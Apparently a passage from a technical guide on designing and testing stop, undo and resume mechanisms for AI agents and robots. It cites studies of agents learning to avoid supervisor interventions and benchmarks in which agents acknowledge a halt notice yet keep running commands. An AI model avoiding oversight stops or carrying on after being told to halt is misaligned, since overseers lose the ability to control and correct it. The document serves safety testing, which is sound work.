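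Some systems deliberately penalise the agent for each stop so that it learns from its supervisor. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows how this can fail. In one test, a supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent whose only reward was −1 for each stop learned to stay away from the ground and never landed, because the stops ruled out some bad behaviour but didn't specify the task.

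One method penalises an agent for departing from an earlier policy that already has some ability to land. This agent learned to land, and it coped well when supervisors stopped it several steps late, although such delays made a simpler agent worse. The supervisors were simulated, so the results may differ with real people. Both agents still learn to avoid stops, which is acceptable only if behaving better is the only way to avoid them.

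For most systems, the first remedy seems best, along with a separate count of stops for each option. People should see this count, but it should not affect the reward. If an option needs stopping in one run out of five, someone can repair or withdraw it.

### Undoing and resuming

Stopping the worker does not undo what it has already done. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whoever controls the environment in which an agent runs is also responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary.

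Some actions can't be undone, so they have to be stopped before they happen. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 600 calls would contain about five. Asking a person to approve each of those in advance takes less effort than the ten reviews in the earlier example. The estimate comes from Claude's reading of individual calls. Nearly half of them were in software engineering, so the rate may differ in other fields.

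A robot's mistakes are harder to reverse than a software agent's. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists irreversible actions and hard-to-verify outcomes among the main difficulties of moving from computers to robots. Only 3 of the 64 benchmarks it surveys explicitly test whether an agent can verify the result of its actions, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a robot would notice a failed recovery.

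For software, the usual tool is a restore point, a saved copy of the files and the agent's state. The system has to keep old copies, because any saved after an error also contain the error. If it saves every 20 steps and a person reviews every 60, an error just after one review may go unnoticed until the next. By then the system has saved three copies that contain the error, so it must keep at least four to still have one from before it.

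*Stop Means Stop* found that resuming from a restore point could also repeat an effect from before the resume point. If an agent makes a payment and then pauses for approval, it may pay again when it resumes. A common safeguard is to give each payment a unique number, so that the bank ignores the duplicate.

The old subgoal may no longer make sense. If the robot's subgoal was "9.9 metres east" and someone pushed the robot down the corridor while its controller was off, the subgoal now points to the wrong place. The manager should recalculate the old subgoal from the current position and compare it with the alternatives.

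Even a worker that keeps the right goal may behave badly after a stop. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones controlled by a policy with memory. A supervisor took over the steering for a second or two, then handed control back. For each flight with an override, the researchers ran another with the same starting conditions and no override. They excluded flights that crashed during the override or just after it, so that the comparison would not count the supervisor's mistakes.

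| Override pattern | Flights that failed although the matching one succeeded |
|---|---|
| Four overrides of 5 steps | about 30% |
| Two overrides of 10 steps | 37% |
| Three overrides of 10 steps | about 35% |
| One override of 20 steps | 48% |

The length of the longest single override mattered more than the total time spent overridden. Part of the harm came from the drone's new position and part from its memory, which had recorded movements that the policy did not choose. When Conrad and colleagues put the memory from an overridden flight into a drone on its normal path, the collision rate rose by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when the policy regained control made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information about other aircraft.

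The successful approach gave the policy an extra input that marks when someone else is in control, and trained it with overrides. The best version had 74% fewer collisions after handback than the standard policy, and 69% fewer failures caused by overrides. Training left the overridden steps out of the policy's action updates but used them for its memory and value estimates. The value estimates still include what happened during an override, so this probably doesn't remove the incentive to avoid one. The test controlled a single drone in a simple flat simulation, and the numbers may not carry over to real aircraft.

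A language-model agent needs a similar record of which calls finished, which stopped partway and what a person changed in the meantime. Without it, the agent may assume that a half-finished file edit succeeded.

### An acceptance test

A stop that works between subgoals may fail in the middle of one, so a test should inject faults at random points within a commitment. For the delivery robot, a trial could run as follows:

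1. Start a trip with a 300-step subgoal, and pick a random step for the fault.
2. At that step, lock the door, freeze a sensor or replace the subgoal with a wrong one.
3. Let the monitor detect the fault, or have a person press the button after a set delay.
4. Clear the stop, let the robot resume, and check the result.
5. Repeat the trip with the same starting conditions and no fault.

In some trials, the tester should also raise the manager's estimate for the current option so high that the manager would never interrupt it. In others, the tester should freeze the manager. The outside stop has to work just as well in both cases. The pass marks below are invented for the delivery robot.

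| Measure | How to count it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction delay | Steps from the fault to the signal, and from the signal to the worker's last action | Second part at most 5 steps in every trial |
| Wasted actions | Actions after the fault that someone has to undo or repeat | 20 on average |
| Recovery rate | Share of stopped trips that finish correctly after clearance, compared with trips without a fault | At least 95% as high |
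| False stops | Stops during trips without a fault | At most 1 per 1,000 steps |

The first part of the reaction delay depends on the monitor and the reviews, and the second on the path the stop signal takes to the worker. If the second part is nearly the same in every trial, the signal is reaching the worker directly. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 300 steps, the signal is being held until the next boundary. An average could hide a few very long delays, so the tester should also record the longest one. With 100 injected faults, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

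For language-model agents, the random stopping points should cover every phase of the work. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends stopping the agent at moments such as before it sends a request, while the model is writing, while an approval request is open, during a tool call and during the wait before a retry. After each stop, the tester checks that no new tool or request has started and no process is still running.

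The model's own account of whether it has stopped is not enough evidence that it has. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) inserts a halt notice into the output of an agent's command, then counts the further commands the agent runs and separately records whether it acknowledges the notice. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an agent fails if it acknowledges a stop but carries on, or if it resumes without clearance. Both tests measure whether the model complies with a request, so a designer should run them alongside a test of the enforced stop.

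Some failures depend on two events happening at almost the same moment and appear only occasionally. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports a stop test that failed once in ten grouped runs for no known reason, and it recommends repeating the phases most prone to such failures thirty times. Thirty repeats have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in ten, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that occurs one time in a hundred. A 95% chance of revealing the rarer fault takes about 300 repeats.
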